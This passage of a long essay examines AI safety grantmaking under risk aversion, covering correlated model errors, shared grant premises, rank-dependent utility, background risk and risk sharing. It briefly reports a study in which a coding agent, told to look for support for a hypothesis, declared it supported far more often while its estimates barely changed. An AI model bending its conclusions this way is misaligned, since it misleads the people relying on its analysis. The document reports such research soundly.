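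Using models from different developers reduces shared errors less than one might expect. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 models on whether statements were true, reading the verdicts from the models' internal activity. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. But the share of false statements that both models accepted was only slightly lower across families than within them (8.9% versus 9.8%), and with another way of reading the verdicts it was slightly higher (8.9% versus 8.4%). How often two models are wrong together also depends on how often each is wrong, so a model from another family can lose the benefit of its greater independence if it is less accurate.

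Agreement among many models can be misleading too. When all nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with about 99.99% for independent judges of the same quality.

The correlation ρ between every pair of models doesn't determine how often all the models fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Josef Chen, 2026) proves this and gives an example with 67 models. All 67 got 5.2% of the mathematics problems wrong, about two and a half times the 2.1% that a standard calculation from their pairwise correlations predicted. The 5.2% figure rests on only 17 such problems, so the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%.

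For example, suppose two grants are independent, each with an even chance of success, and a third succeeds only if exactly one of them does. Any two of the three are uncorrelated, but the chance that all three fail is 25%, compared with 12.5% if all three were independent.

There is also evidence that AI need not make research more uniform. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked two AI agents whether immigration reduces support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had already studied with the same data. Over 20 runs each, OpenAI's Codex used methods as varied as the human teams', and Anthropic's Claude Code tried nearly three times as many analyses. But when the researchers told the agents to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of Claude Code's runs that concluded it was supported rose from 10% to 90%, although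 its estimates hardly changed. An instruction shared by many projects could therefore lead them to the same wrong conclusion even if their analyses were very different.

AI seems less varied when it chooses what to study. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) compared 219,655 AI-generated research ideas in 155 areas of science with human papers in the same areas, and found the AI ideas 7.5% less spread out. Most of the models were fairly small, but the gap was wider for the one large commercial model in the study, GPT-5.4, at about 11%. The choice of what to study probably matters more for shared premises than the choice of method, because ten different analyses of one approach still depend on that approach being workable.

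In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at Britain's AI Security Institute expect automated alignment research to be more correlated than human research, because copies of an AI share their parameters, training data and training process. They imagine ten AI-written papers that each provide evidence that a new model isn't secretly pursuing its own goals. Together the papers look convincing, but if all ten assume the same theory of how models behave, the danger is much greater than it seems. Human researchers also share assumptions, so the claim that AI will be worse is still a prediction, but the results on correlated errors make it reasonable.

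### Why grant records can't settle the matter

To estimate ρ from past grants, a funder would need a record of each grant's premises, a definition of success fixed in advance, and all the results, including failures. The grants would also have to fall into many groups, each with a different premise, so that the funder could check whether successes cluster in some groups. One group would not be enough, because its shared premise turns out only one way. If the premise is true, the successes are scattered as independent ones would be. If it is false, every grant fails, which could also mean that the grants were worse than expected.

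Existing records are far too small to determine whether grants share a premise. In a payout report for the Long-Term Future Fund, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues count 327 grants paid between January 2022 and April 2023, and 52 grantees asked the fund to leave them out of its public reports. If those 327 grants had the same odds as the 1,000 in the earlier example, the chance of no successes would be 19% with separate premises and 52% with a shared one. The chance of exactly three successes would be 14% and 11%, respectively. The fund could not confidently infer from either result which kind of portfolio it had.

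Comparing groups doesn't help much when successes are rare. If the fund divided 1,000 such grants into a hundred groups of ten, with the grants in each group sharing a premise, it could expect about 0.2 pairs of successes within the same group, compared with 0.1 if all the grants were independent. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the fund would need roughly 80,000 grants, which would take more than 300 years at its pace in that period.

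Feedback is also slow, partly because, as Bowkis and colleagues argue, researchers can't safely deploy a dangerous system just to test their methods. Funders could instead record earlier steps, such as whether a method still works on the next generation of models and whether a developer adopts it. These steps succeed more often than whole grants do, and the results arrive within a few years. But two methods that seem unrelated today may still fail together on a more capable model.

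Alternatively, an evaluator can estimate the probabilities by judgement and calculate ρ from the earlier formula. For example, suppose developers are 50% likely to cooperate, and each grant has a 20% chance of success if they do and 2% if they don't. The correlation is then about 0.08, and a hundred such grants are equivalent to about 11 independent ones. This is probably the best method available, though its accuracy depends on the estimates.

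Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that when failures must be extremely rare, no experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently. Grants pose a similar problem, except that successes are the rare events. As the example of 1,000 grants showed, a correlation too small to detect in any realistic record can halve the chance that at least one grant succeeds.

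## Does aversion to risk count against one large gamble on AI safety?

If most of a funder's grants share the same premises, the portfolio is close to one large gamble, and a risk-averse funder can't use the many-gambles argument to justify taking it. They may still have good reason to take it, depending on whether they are averse to risk in the result of each grant, in the difference their whole portfolio makes, or in how well the world goes overall.

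### Insurance or a lottery ticket

The earlier portfolio of 1,000 grants cuts the chance of an AI catastrophe from 20% to 15%. If survival is worth 100 and catastrophe 0, the expected gain is 5. A funder with r(p) = p² could value the portfolio at much more than 5 or at almost nothing.

Risk aversion about total value applies to the world as a whole. Without the portfolio, the world has an REU of 100 × 0.8² = 64; with it, the REU is 100 × 0.85² = 72.25. The portfolio is therefore worth 8.25, more than its expected value. Like fire insurance, it helps only when things would otherwise have gone badly.

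Difference-making risk aversion applies to what the funder changes. The portfolio has a 5% chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 95% chance of making no difference, so a funder with this aversion values it at only 100 × 0.05² = 0.25.

A funder can also apply risk aversion to each grant separately. Each grant has a 1 in 20,000 chance of being the one that prevents the catastrophe, and the values of the thousand grants add up to only 0.00025. Dividing the same work into 10,000 smaller grants would cut the total to a tenth, although the world would be no different. A funder therefore has little reason to judge grants this way, but an organisation may do so if it rewards staff for the success of their own grants.

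| What the funder is risk-averse about | Catastrophe falls from 20% to 15% | Catastrophe falls from 90% to 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (expected value) | 5 | 5 |
| Total value of the world | 8.25 | 1.25 |
| Difference the portfolio makes | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Difference each grant makes, added up | 0.00025 | 0.00025 |

The last column shows that insurance reasoning works only if survival is already likely. When the chance of catastrophe is 90%, survival is a lucky result, and a risk-averse funder gives less weight to lucky results. If s is the chance of survival without the portfolio and d is the amount the portfolio adds, the gain to this funder is 100 × (2sd + d²). This exceeds the expected gain of 100 × d only if the average of s and s + d is above 50%. If catastrophe would be certain without the portfolio, the gain falls to 0.25, the same as the difference-making figure.

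The starting risk can change the funder's decision. Suppose the money could instead do some other good certain to be worth 2, whether or not the catastrophe happens. A funder who is risk-averse about total value chooses the AI safety portfolio when the risk starts at 20% (8.25 against 2), but the alternative when it starts at 90% (1.25 against 2). Square-root utility leads to the same two choices. The concerned experts the Forecasting Research Institute brought together in 2023 put the risk by 2100 at 20%. A risk-averse funder has more reason than a risk-neutral one to pay for AI safety if they agree with those experts, and less if they think catastrophe is nearly inevitable.

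All the grants bear on the same event, so if each success removes the same amount of risk, none of these figures depends on whether the grants share a premise.

### If survival could be worse than extinction

The insurance argument assumes that catastrophe is the worst thing that can happen. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, asks what a risk-averse person should do if it isn't. The paper addresses longtermists, who think the most urgent priorities are those that improve or protect the distant future. Its model has four possible futures, measured in years of extremely happy human life:

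| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can give to a Happy Future Fund, which lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, or to a Quiet End Foundation, which works for a peaceful end to humanity and raises that probability by the same amount. The probabilities of the other three outcomes rise or fall in proportion. The Happy Future Fund has far higher expected value, since a gift to it adds the equivalent of about a billion years of extremely happy life. But a donor with r(p) = p¹·⁵, or one who is more risk-averse, ranks the Quiet End Foundation first, doing nothing second, and the Happy Future Fund last.

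The reversal happens because both extreme futures are very unlikely. With r(p) = p², the long happy future gets a weight of 1 in 10 billion, while the long miserable one gets about 2 in 10 million. The miserable future therefore gets about 2,000 times as much weight, even though it is a hundred times less likely.

Pettigrew then argues that even people who don't mind risk should choose as if they did. In Pettigrew's example, the leader of eight roped hikers must decide whether to attempt a dangerous stretch, and can't consult the others. If she falls, they will all be badly hurt. They agree about the odds and about how much the summit is worth, but three would turn back and five would go on. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, and infers that anyone whose decision might harm other people should give extra weight to the more risk-averse among them. Since most people are risk-averse, and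 future people probably will be too, everyone might then have to favour the Quiet End Foundation.

Pettigrew does not endorse this conclusion. Many readers will take it as a reason to reject the longtermists' ethical assumptions, and Pettigrew remains agnostic about whether they should.

The first argument depends heavily on its numbers. Pettigrew shows that the result holds for any probability of extinction, but it is much more sensitive to the value of the middling future, which has almost all the probability. That future may last a billion years, yet it is assumed to be worth only as much as ten years in which everyone alive today is extremely happy. With r(p) = p², the Happy Future Fund ranks first if the middling future is slightly more than ten times as valuable, or if the long miserable future is slightly more than ten times less likely.

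Risk aversion makes much less difference if a good future is likely. Suppose the catastrophe in the earlier example, where the portfolio cuts its chance from 20% to 15%, is extinction. Suppose also that some of the surviving worlds turn out terrible, with a value of −100. A risk-neutral funder would stop wanting to prevent extinction once half the surviving worlds were terrible. For a funder with r(p) = p², the threshold is about 42%. So in this case, risk aversion can turn a funder against preventing extinction only if they already think survival is almost as likely to go badly as to go well.

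### Whose attitude to risk should count?

Andreas Mogensen's *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (2022) illustrates a problem for the second argument with an example of two people. Either both get a welfare of 5 for certain, or a coin toss gives one of them 11 and the other 0. Both have r(p) = p², so each values the toss at 11 × ¼ = 2.75 and prefers the certain 5. But total welfare is certain to be 11 with the toss and 10 without it.

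Pettigrew would combine people's attitudes to risk into one group attitude and apply it to total welfare. Since the total involves no risk, this leads to choosing the toss, against the wishes of both people. Mogensen argues that a method with this result can't rest on respect for people's attitudes to risk. Such respect is a reason to let each person evaluate their own prospects and then combine the evaluations, but that leads to the choice that is certain to produce less total welfare. Pettigrew's argument was aimed at people who care only about how good outcomes are, and they can't accept that choice.

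Combining people's own evaluations is also hard to extend to the distant future, because different choices lead to different people being born. Mogensen holds that people have no defined welfare in outcomes where they never exist, so someone who might never exist has no overall prospect to evaluate. One could instead evaluate each possible population separately and then apply REU across the populations. But in one of Mogensen's examples, adding a person whose life is worth living to one possible outcome then lowers the gamble's value from 6.67 to 4.55.

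*Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (Kowalczyk and Venkatesh 2024, in *The Monist*) explains the hiking case more simply. The leader should turn back because she has no right to expose the others to serious harm without their consent. This also explains why a doctor may carry out a risky but promising procedure on a patient who has agreed to it, even without knowing the patient's general attitude to risk.

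They add that choices can affect which attitudes to risk exist. Suppose a couple could have a child now or a different child later. The first might be very happy or very unhappy, and would grow up cautious. The second would certainly be satisfied, but would grow up to love risk. Whichever child they have, that child's attitude to risk implies that they should have had the other one.

These replies don't answer Pettigrew's first argument, because it concerns donors who are risk-averse themselves. But Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also question whether hastening extinction is a sensible way to prevent a miserable future. Working directly against causes of misery such as permanent totalitarianism would probably be more effective. For the same reduction in the chance of a miserable future, anyone should prefer a good future to extinction, whatever their attitude to risk. A peaceful end to humanity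 is also unrealistic. The available ways to hasten extinction include war and reckless AI development, and either could leave people alive in terrible conditions. A risk-averse funder who fears a miserable future therefore has a reason to support safety work that also makes such a future less likely, rather than leave the field.

One of their examples counts against REU itself. Suppose civilisations have a 30% chance of becoming dystopias, worth −100 per planet, and a 70% chance of becoming utopias, worth 100. With r(p) = p², the gamble isn't worth taking, so humanity will choose to go extinct. If it waits, it has an even chance of developing the technology to stop the same gamble on a second planet. Waiting seems better, but its REU is −15.5, compared with −2 for going extinct at once. This is because the even chance of an empty second planet, worth 0, reduces the weight on utopia more than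 the weight on dystopia. Someone who accepts REU therefore can't always use the common argument that preventing extinction is good because survival gives humanity time to learn and act.

### Is it a mistake to care about one's own difference?

Difference-making risk aversion is a more common reason to avoid AI safety grants. A donor may accept that such a grant has the highest expected value and still refuse it because it will almost certainly achieve nothing. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) give two arguments, one about individuals and one about groups, that refusing for this reason can't be purely benevolent. They define pure benevolence as preferring whatever makes the world better.

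Here is a version of their individual case. The numbers show how good the world will be after a fair coin toss:

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 30 |

A gives the world an even chance of 20 or 10, and B gives it an even chance of 30 or 10. Anyone who cares only about the world should choose B. But A is certain to improve on doing nothing by 10, while B improves on it by either 0 or 30. If the donor applies r(p) = p² to the difference they make, A is worth 10 and B is worth 7.5, so they choose A. They would still choose A even if B's better outcome were 39.

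In the group case, two donors, Rio and Renzo, each choose between a safe project and a risky one. The safe project saves two lives but also does harm as bad as losing half a life. The risky project has an even chance of saving four people or nobody, and if both donors choose it, exactly one of their projects will succeed. With r(p) = p², each donor values the risky project at 1 and the safe one at 1.5, so both choose the safe one. Their two safe projects are together worth three lives, while two risky projects would have been certain to save four.

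A large funder can make the same mistake internally. If two programme officers each try to avoid failures in their own grants, they may turn down a pair of projects that would be safe in combination. Judging the portfolio as a whole avoids this. But Greaves and colleagues doubt that there is a good reason to consider only one group's actions rather than everyone's, and considering everyone's seems to lead back to caring about how the world goes.

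Shared premises weaken the group argument. Rio and Renzo's risks cancel out because one project succeeds exactly when the other fails. If both projects relied on the same premise, the donors would have an even chance of saving eight people or nobody, and playing safe would no longer be certain to do worse. AI safety funders who all bet on the same premises are closer to this case. Shared premises don't affect the argument about individuals, because it doesn't depend on what anyone else does.

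Greaves and colleagues don't claim that it is always wrong to care about the difference one makes oneself. A donor may want a meaningful life, and having saved a few hundred children probably contributes more to that than having paid for research that turned out not to matter. They reply that if the meaning is supposed to come from being benevolent, it makes little sense to seek it in a way that conflicts with benevolence. This is convincing for a foundation whose stated purpose is to reduce the risk of catastrophe, but less so for private donors who openly want some of their giving to achieve something they can see.

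### The worry about doing harm

A better reason to care about one's own difference is that a grant might make things worse. Suppose the portfolio has a 6% chance of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, and a 1% chance of causing one that wouldn't have. The overall risk still falls from 20% to 15%, so the portfolio is still worth 8.25 to a funder who is risk-averse about total value. For the difference-making funder, the REU is now −100 + 100 × 0.99² + 100 × 0.06², or −1.63. That funder ranks the portfolio below doing nothing, although it is six times as likely to prevent a catastrophe as to cause one.

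This portfolio would be worth funding only if it were about 33 times as likely to prevent a catastrophe as to cause one. A single grant with a 1 in 20,000 chance of preventing one would need a ratio of about 40,000 to 1. Hardly any policy campaign or research project could meet that standard, because an ill-judged law or a published technique can always backfire.

Many people think causing a disaster is worse than failing to prevent one, and on that view harm should get some extra weight. But a funder who applies r(p) = p² to the difference also penalises safe inaction very little, however many people die as a result.

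In *Better difference-making views*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, St Jules (2024) sympathises with difference-making risk aversion but rejects the standard version. St Jules objects that it can rule out almost any action. Suppose that either acting or not acting will lead to a tornado, with equal probability, and nobody can predict which. The difference-making funder gives more weight to the tornado that acting might cause than to the one it might avert, and so does nothing. St Jules also objects that the standard version gives special status to whatever counts as the default.

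The choice of default can have a large effect. If the default is to make no grants, the original portfolio (the one that can't cause harm) has an REU of 0.25. If the funder already makes these grants and treats continuing as the default, stopping has a 5% chance of allowing a catastrophe, and its REU is −100 + 100 × 0.95² = −9.75. So the same funder would have almost no reason to start the programme but a strong reason not to stop it.

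St Jules suggests several alternatives. One is to rank the possible outcomes of each option from worst to best and compare them in that order, so it no longer matters which chance events lead to which outcome. This removes the tornado problem. In the example of the portfolio that might do harm, the 1% of catastrophes it causes cancel out part of the 6% it prevents, and its value rises from −1.63 to 0.25. With this method, the funder no longer rejects a useful portfolio for fear of doing harm, but still places a low value on a small chance of success.

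Another alternative gives less than proportional weight to very large harms as well as very large benefits, so that harm no longer counts for more than help. A third alternative treats each option in turn as the default. This can make someone more willing to take long shots than a risk-neutral person, because when the long shot is the default, choosing the safe option means risking an enormous loss. The drawback is that the ranking of two options can depend on whether a third option is available. St Jules finds that acceptable in some cases, if there is a good explanation.

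The first two of these proposals still favour a safe alternative over a small chance of preventing a catastrophe, whereas the third may favour the small chance. A funder therefore can't cite "difference-making" as a reason against AI safety grants without saying how they measure the difference.

### How much risk aversion does it take?

In 2023, Laura Duffy of the research group Rethink Priorities tried to quantify these distinctions in *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* She compared work on global health, animal welfare and existential risk, which is the risk of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. For existential risk, she used two generic projects instead of actual AI safety grants. One was conservative. The other was riskier, with a higher expected value but a lower chance of having any effect and a greater chance of backfiring. Duffy modelled each project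 on the assumption that preventing a catastrophe would matter for 100 to 1,000 years, and again for 10,000 to 100,000 years.

By expected value, the projects with longer-lasting effects were between five and a hundred times as cost-effective as the best alternatives, which were campaigns for caged hens and a hypothetical project to improve conditions for farmed shrimp. The same was true when Duffy applied REU to the state of the world. This fits the insurance argument, but the model did not account for Pettigrew's objection, because its bad states were combinations of an existential catastrophe and the suffering of hens and shrimp, and none was a long and miserable human future.

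Difference-making risk aversion gave very different results. In two of Duffy's models, a project made a difference only if it prevented a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. In these models, even slight risk aversion made the riskier project worse than doing nothing, and moderate risk aversion made the conservative project worse than doing nothing too.

Duffy's benchmark for moderate risk aversion is a choice between saving 10 people for certain and having some chance of saving 1,000. A risk-neutral person takes the gamble if the chance is above 1%. Someone who needs at least 3% would reject every existential-risk project in the REU version of the difference-making model. A person with r(p) = p², the standard example of risk aversion, would need 10%, well above the 3% that already rules out these projects.

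Rethink Priorities reran the model in November 2023 after changing its figures for the burden of malaria, according to a companion report. The change affected only the results for REU about the world. In *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, a talk summarising the wider project, Clatterbuck (2024) said that different models of risk often recommend different existential-risk projects, though they agree about some.

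They may agree on conservative projects. Duffy's third difference-making model counted a lower probability of catastrophe as a difference, whether or not a catastrophe would have happened, and penalised projects whose effect on that probability was uncertain. The riskier project lost much of its advantage, and when the penalty was high it became worse than doing nothing. A project that was likely to have some effect and unlikely to backfire could remain cost-effective.

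Counting reductions in risk this way also makes shared premises matter again. In the example of the 1,000 grants, a funder who applies r(p) = p² to the percentage points removed switches to the safe grants if the risky ones share a premise, and so accepts a higher chance of catastrophe.

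## Do other arguments for risk neutrality survive shared premises?

The many-gambles argument is one of several arguments for risk neutrality, so its failure doesn't show that risk aversion is right. Others appeal to uncertainty already in the world, to similar agents elsewhere in the universe, to sharing risk among many people, or to principles of choice that don't mention a series of gambles. Most of these also require some form of independence, though not always between grants.

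### Background risk

People who care about how well the world goes overall face a lot of uncertainty that their choices can't affect. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) argues that this background risk should make even very risk-averse people choose almost as if they were risk-neutral.

The argument rests on stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. Expected utility theory and REU both favour the dominant option whatever the agent's attitude to risk, and Tarsney knows of no widely discussed theory of rational choice that doesn't.

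A gamble with an even chance of saving two lives or losing one doesn't dominate doing nothing when taken alone, because it could lose a life. But the rest of the world also contains an unknown amount of value, which we can measure in units of one life. For any target total, winning the gamble brings the world up to the target if this background value falls short by up to two units, while losing brings the world below the target if the background exceeds it by less than one unit. The first range is twice as wide as the second, so if the background is spread out smoothly enough, the gamble raises the chance of reaching the target. If that is true of every target, the gamble dominates doing nothing.

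This requires a background that is wide compared with the gamble and whose extreme values become unlikely no faster than exponentially. Tarsney's example uses a modest background, with a 95% chance of lying within 500 lives of its average. Suppose a gamble has a 50% chance of losing one life and a smaller chance of saving two. Its expected value is positive if the chance of saving two is above 25%, and it dominates doing nothing if that chance is above about 25.2%.

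The result is much weaker for long shots. If the prize is 2,000 lives, the gamble has positive expected value when the chance of winning is above 0.025%, but it isn't dominant until the chance is about 0.3%, twelve times higher. Tarsney counts this as an advantage because it lets people turn down offers like Pascal's mugging.

*Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple rule for how much background risk is enough to make a favourable bet worth taking for anyone. Applied to Samuelson's lunchtime bet, the rule implies that anyone should accept a single toss for $200 against $100 if their wealth already has an independent risk with a standard deviation of about $294. This assumes the background risk has a Laplace distribution, which has exponential tails. Under that assumption, the standard deviation needed grows in proportion to the stakes,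 so a bet ten times as large needs one of about $2,940.

Tarsney thinks that anyone who cares about the total value in the universe has more than enough uncertainty about it for his argument. Nobody knows how many beings there are or how good their lives are, and cosmologists have no upper limit for the size of the universe. Tarsney conservatively estimates that the middle half of the probability distribution for total value spans at least a billion lives' worth.

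Tarsney uses the case of Methuselah to answer the objection that it may seem absurd for beings in distant galaxies to affect a choice between grants. Methuselah is the only sentient being in the universe, and he must choose between 100 happy years for certain and a 10% chance of 1,500. Either choice seems reasonable. But suppose a box will later add or subtract a random number of years, typically in the thousands. The gamble now gives him a better chance of reaching any given total, so it is hard to see what could justify choosing the certain 100 years.

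That reasoning requires the box's number to be independent of the gamble's outcome. If the long shot paid off only when the box produced one of its highest numbers, it would not raise the chance of reaching any lower total, whereas the certain 100 years would.

### When the grant and the future share a premise

We can use Stefánsson's second argument for social risk-taking to measure how much this matters. The planner with r(p) = p² refuses the earlier gamble of losing 1 unit of wellbeing or gaining 2 when it is offered alone, because its REU is −0.25. But Stefánsson supposes that the planner already faces a risky future, with a total wellbeing of −5, 0, 100, 200 or 205 and probabilities of 5%, 20%, 50%, 20% and 5%. Adding the gamble to this future raises its REU from 62.025 to 62.274, so the planner should accept.

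If the planner knew that the future would be worth exactly 100, adding the gamble would lower the REU to 99.75, because losing the gamble would be the worst outcome and REU gives it extra weight. In the risky future, a loss of 1 unit is minor compared with the other things that could go wrong, and it is as likely in good futures as in bad ones.

Stefánsson's figures assume that the gamble is independent of the future. The following table adds the two extreme alternatives:

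| How the gamble relates to the future | REU of future and gamble | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 62.274 | +0.249 |
| Wins in the better half of futures, loses in the worse half | 61.775 | −0.250 |
| Wins in the worse half of futures, loses in the better half | 62.900 | +0.875 |

When the gamble wins only in good futures, the background risk doesn't make it any more attractive to the planner. The change of −0.25 equals the gamble's value to the planner on its own, because under REU the values of two risks add up if the risks always rise and fall together. When the gamble wins in bad futures, it acts as insurance, and the planner values it at more than its expected value of 0.5.

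AI safety grants could be in the second row. If alignment is hopelessly hard, technical research fails and the future is probably bad, whereas if it is manageable, the research has a chance and the future is probably better. The earlier choice was between 1,000 risky grants on a shared premise and 1,000 safe grants, where each success does a separate piece of good. Leaving aside the luck specific to each grant, the risky ones yield ten successes if the premise is true and none if it is false, while the safe ones yield three either way. Choosing the risky grants is therefore a gamble that gains seven successes or loses three.

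How a funder with r(p) = p² should value this gamble depends on how well the premise separates good futures from bad. Pick one possible future at random in which the premise is true and one in which it is false, and let s be the chance that the second is better. If the gamble is small compared with the uncertainty about the future:

Value of choosing the risky grants = 5s − 0.5

If the premise has no bearing on the future, s is one half and the value is 2 successes, the same as the difference in expected value. If every future in which the premise is true is better than every future in which it is false, s is zero and the value is −0.5, as it would be with no background risk. The funder should choose the risky grants if s is above 10%. So for this moderately risk-averse funder, background risk still supports the risky grants unless the premise largely determines how well the future goes.

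Tarsney's conclusion applies to more people, since it covers everyone who respects stochastic dominance, but it also fails more easily. The risky grants dominate only if they have the higher expected value at every level of background value. In this example, the premise must have a probability of more than 30% however bad the future turns out to be. That probability may be much lower in the worst futures if they are bad mainly because alignment was hopeless. A funder who gives enough weight to the worst outcomes can then refuse the risky grants without violating dominance.

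Alignment could also turn out to be easy, in which case the future is good without the research. Suppose the hopeless, moderate and easy scenarios are equally likely, and a portfolio does modest good only in the moderate one. With r(p) = p², the three scenarios get weights of 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9. The moderate scenario's weight equals its probability, so the funder values the portfolio at its expected value. A shared premise therefore counts against a grant only if the grant tends to succeed in the better futures, which isn't the case for some of the premises behind AI safety grants.

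Stefánsson's exception for gambles that risk a catastrophe applies to this argument too, even when a grant shares no premise with the rest of the world.

A funder's other decisions can also serve as background, and Wilkinson relies on this to extend the long-run theorems to a one-off choice. The other gambles needn't resemble that choice, but they must be independent of it.

The earlier example of 10,000 coin flips shows why. Those flips, each saving two people or nobody, led an agent with r(p) = p² to take an even chance of saving 100 people instead of a certain 40. If one toss decides the gamble and all the flips, the gamble has an REU of 20,100 × ¼ = 5,025 and the certain 40 has an REU of 40 + 20,000 × ¼ = 5,040, so the agent prefers the certain 40 again. A foundation that makes thousands of AI safety grants on the same premise therefore can't use those grants as background for one more.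 Its grants for malaria nets or farm animals would serve better as background, if they are large enough.

### Similar agents in a very large universe

Evidential decision theory says you should judge an option by what you would expect to happen if you learned you had chosen it. Philosophers usually explain it with Newcomb's problem, in which you can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she expected you to take only that box, and nothing if she expected you to take both. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, because that choice is strong evidence that the million is inside. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because your choice can't change what the predictor has already done.

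*Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?* (Wilkinson 2022) argues that anyone who accepts evidential decision theory must in practice be risk-neutral about moral choices. The universe probably contains a huge number of agents who resemble you and face similar decisions. If you choose the risky option, you learn that many of them probably do too. Morally, the good they do counts as much as the good you do, so you are in effect choosing a policy for all of them. Together, their choices and yours form the long series of gambles that a single agent lacks.

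With a finite number of agents, the argument has the same limits that Wilkinson found in the ordinary long run. In one example, agents can save one person for certain or take a 1 in 37 chance of saving 38. Wilkinson says 1,000 repetitions are enough for both square-root utility and r(p) = p² to favour the gamble. That is right for square-root utility, but r(p) = p² requires about 16,500 repetitions. A large universe might easily contain that many similar agents, but for any finite number, some risk-averse people would still choose to save one person for certain.

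Wilkinson therefore relies mainly on the possibility that the universe is infinite, as several leading cosmological theories imply. An infinite universe would contain infinitely many similar agents, and both options would lead to infinite total value. To compare the totals, Wilkinson draws a sphere around any point in space and time, adds up the difference in value between the options inside it, and lets the sphere grow. An option's outcome is better if it eventually gets ahead and stays ahead, wherever the sphere started. By the law of large numbers, the option with the higher expected value is certain to win this comparison, so risk aversion makes no difference.

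Wilkinson answers several objections. The argument works even if some agents tend to do the opposite of what you do, as long as they are a minority. It also works if you doubt that the universe is infinite, because even a small chance that it is gives the option with the higher expected value a chance of being infinitely better, against at most a finite loss. Only people with extreme attitudes to risk would decline that gamble.

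The results of the agents' choices may also depend on each other. If a strategy works for you, that is some evidence that it works for others. Wilkinson replies that a version of the law of large numbers, proved by Sergei Bernstein in 1927, allows for dependence if the variance of each result is bounded and the correlation between two results falls to zero as the agents get further apart. Wilkinson finds this plausible, because your success should tell you less about agents the further away they are.

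In a comment on Wilkinson's argument, St Jules objects that some correlations don't fade with distance. How hard AI is to align, what consciousness requires, and how prone powerful individuals are to destructive conflict may all be much the same in every galaxy. An infinite universe should also contain infinitely many agents in almost exactly your situation, whose results would depend on the same facts as yours. One could pick out a set of agents whose correlations do fade, but that would leave out infinitely many others.

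The example of the 1,000 grants shows what follows if St Jules is right. Suppose infinitely many funders face the choice between the risky and safe grants, and a single premise is either true for all of them or false for all of them. If they choose the risky grants, there is a 50% chance that every funder gets about ten successes instead of three, and a 50% chance that every funder gets none. Under evidential decision theory, the risky policy is therefore equally likely to be infinitely better or infinitely worse than the safe one, so the stakes become infinite but the risk remains.

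St Jules considers settling the premise first and then applying the law of large numbers within each case, as one can with grants that share a premise. As before, though, different options may be best in different cases. Even so, St Jules calls Wilkinson's argument the biggest source of doubt about risk aversion and thinks it gives some reason to be less risk-averse.

How strongly this argument supports risk neutrality depends on the premise. Some premises are local facts, such as whether the US Congress passes a law, whether one company adopts a safety technique or whether a particular donor's fortune survives. Many grants on Earth may depend on them, but similar agents elsewhere have their own legislatures, companies and donors, so good and bad outcomes average out over the whole universe. An evidentialist can therefore be close to risk-neutral about local premises, however many of a funder's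 grants share them. Other premises look more like universal facts, such as whether anyone can understand how large neural networks work, or keep control of a system much more capable than themselves. Even these may vary, since other civilisations could build AI in very different ways, but the agents most like you are the most likely to be building the same kind.

The same distinction applies to Tarsney's argument. The value of distant galaxies doesn't depend on how Congress votes, so it can serve as independent background for a grant that depends on the vote. But that value may not be independent of how hard alignment is, because advanced civilisations elsewhere may have survived or failed for the same reason that a grant on Earth succeeds or fails. St Jules makes a similar point about consciousness. Uncertainty about which kinds of mind can have good or bad lives affects both the value of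 a local project and the value of almost everything else in the universe.

### Sharing the risk among many people

Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind showed in *Uncertainty and the Evaluation of Public Investment Decisions* (1970) that if a government spreads a project's returns across enough taxpayers, the total cost of bearing the risk becomes negligible. The government should then judge the project by its expected return, even if every taxpayer is risk-averse.

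If each of n taxpayers has absolute risk aversion A, and the project's return has variance σ², each taxpayer's share has a variance of σ²/n². The amount that one of them would pay to be rid of the risk is about ½Aσ²/n². Adding this up over all n gives:

Total cost of risk = ½Aσ² / n

Suppose a project's return has a standard deviation of $100 million, and each taxpayer's absolute risk aversion is 0.00002 per dollar, as it is for someone with logarithmic utility and $50,000 in wealth. If 100 million taxpayers share the return equally, each share has a standard deviation of $1, and together they would pay about $1,000 to avoid the risk.

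This argument needs only one project, so a government's projects don't have to be independent of one another, but the project's return must be independent of the taxpayers' other income. Luc Baumstark and Christian Gollier (2014), in *The Relevance and the Limits of the Arrow-Lind Theorem*, stress that many public investments don't meet this condition, because they pay off most when the economy is doing well. The cost of risk then includes a second term, A times the covariance between the project's return and a taxpayer's income, which doesn't shrink as the number of taxpayers grows. In the example, if each taxpayer's income has a standard deviation of $5,000 and a correlation of 0.1 with the project's return, the total cost of risk rises from $1,000 to about $1 million.

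The other main criticism is that sharing a risk doesn't always divide it. Anthony Fisher (1973), in *Environmental Externalities and the Arrow-Lind Public Investment Theorem*, pointed out that some risks are public goods or public bads. If a project may pollute the air, adding residents doesn't reduce anyone's exposure, so the total cost of the risk grows with the number of residents.

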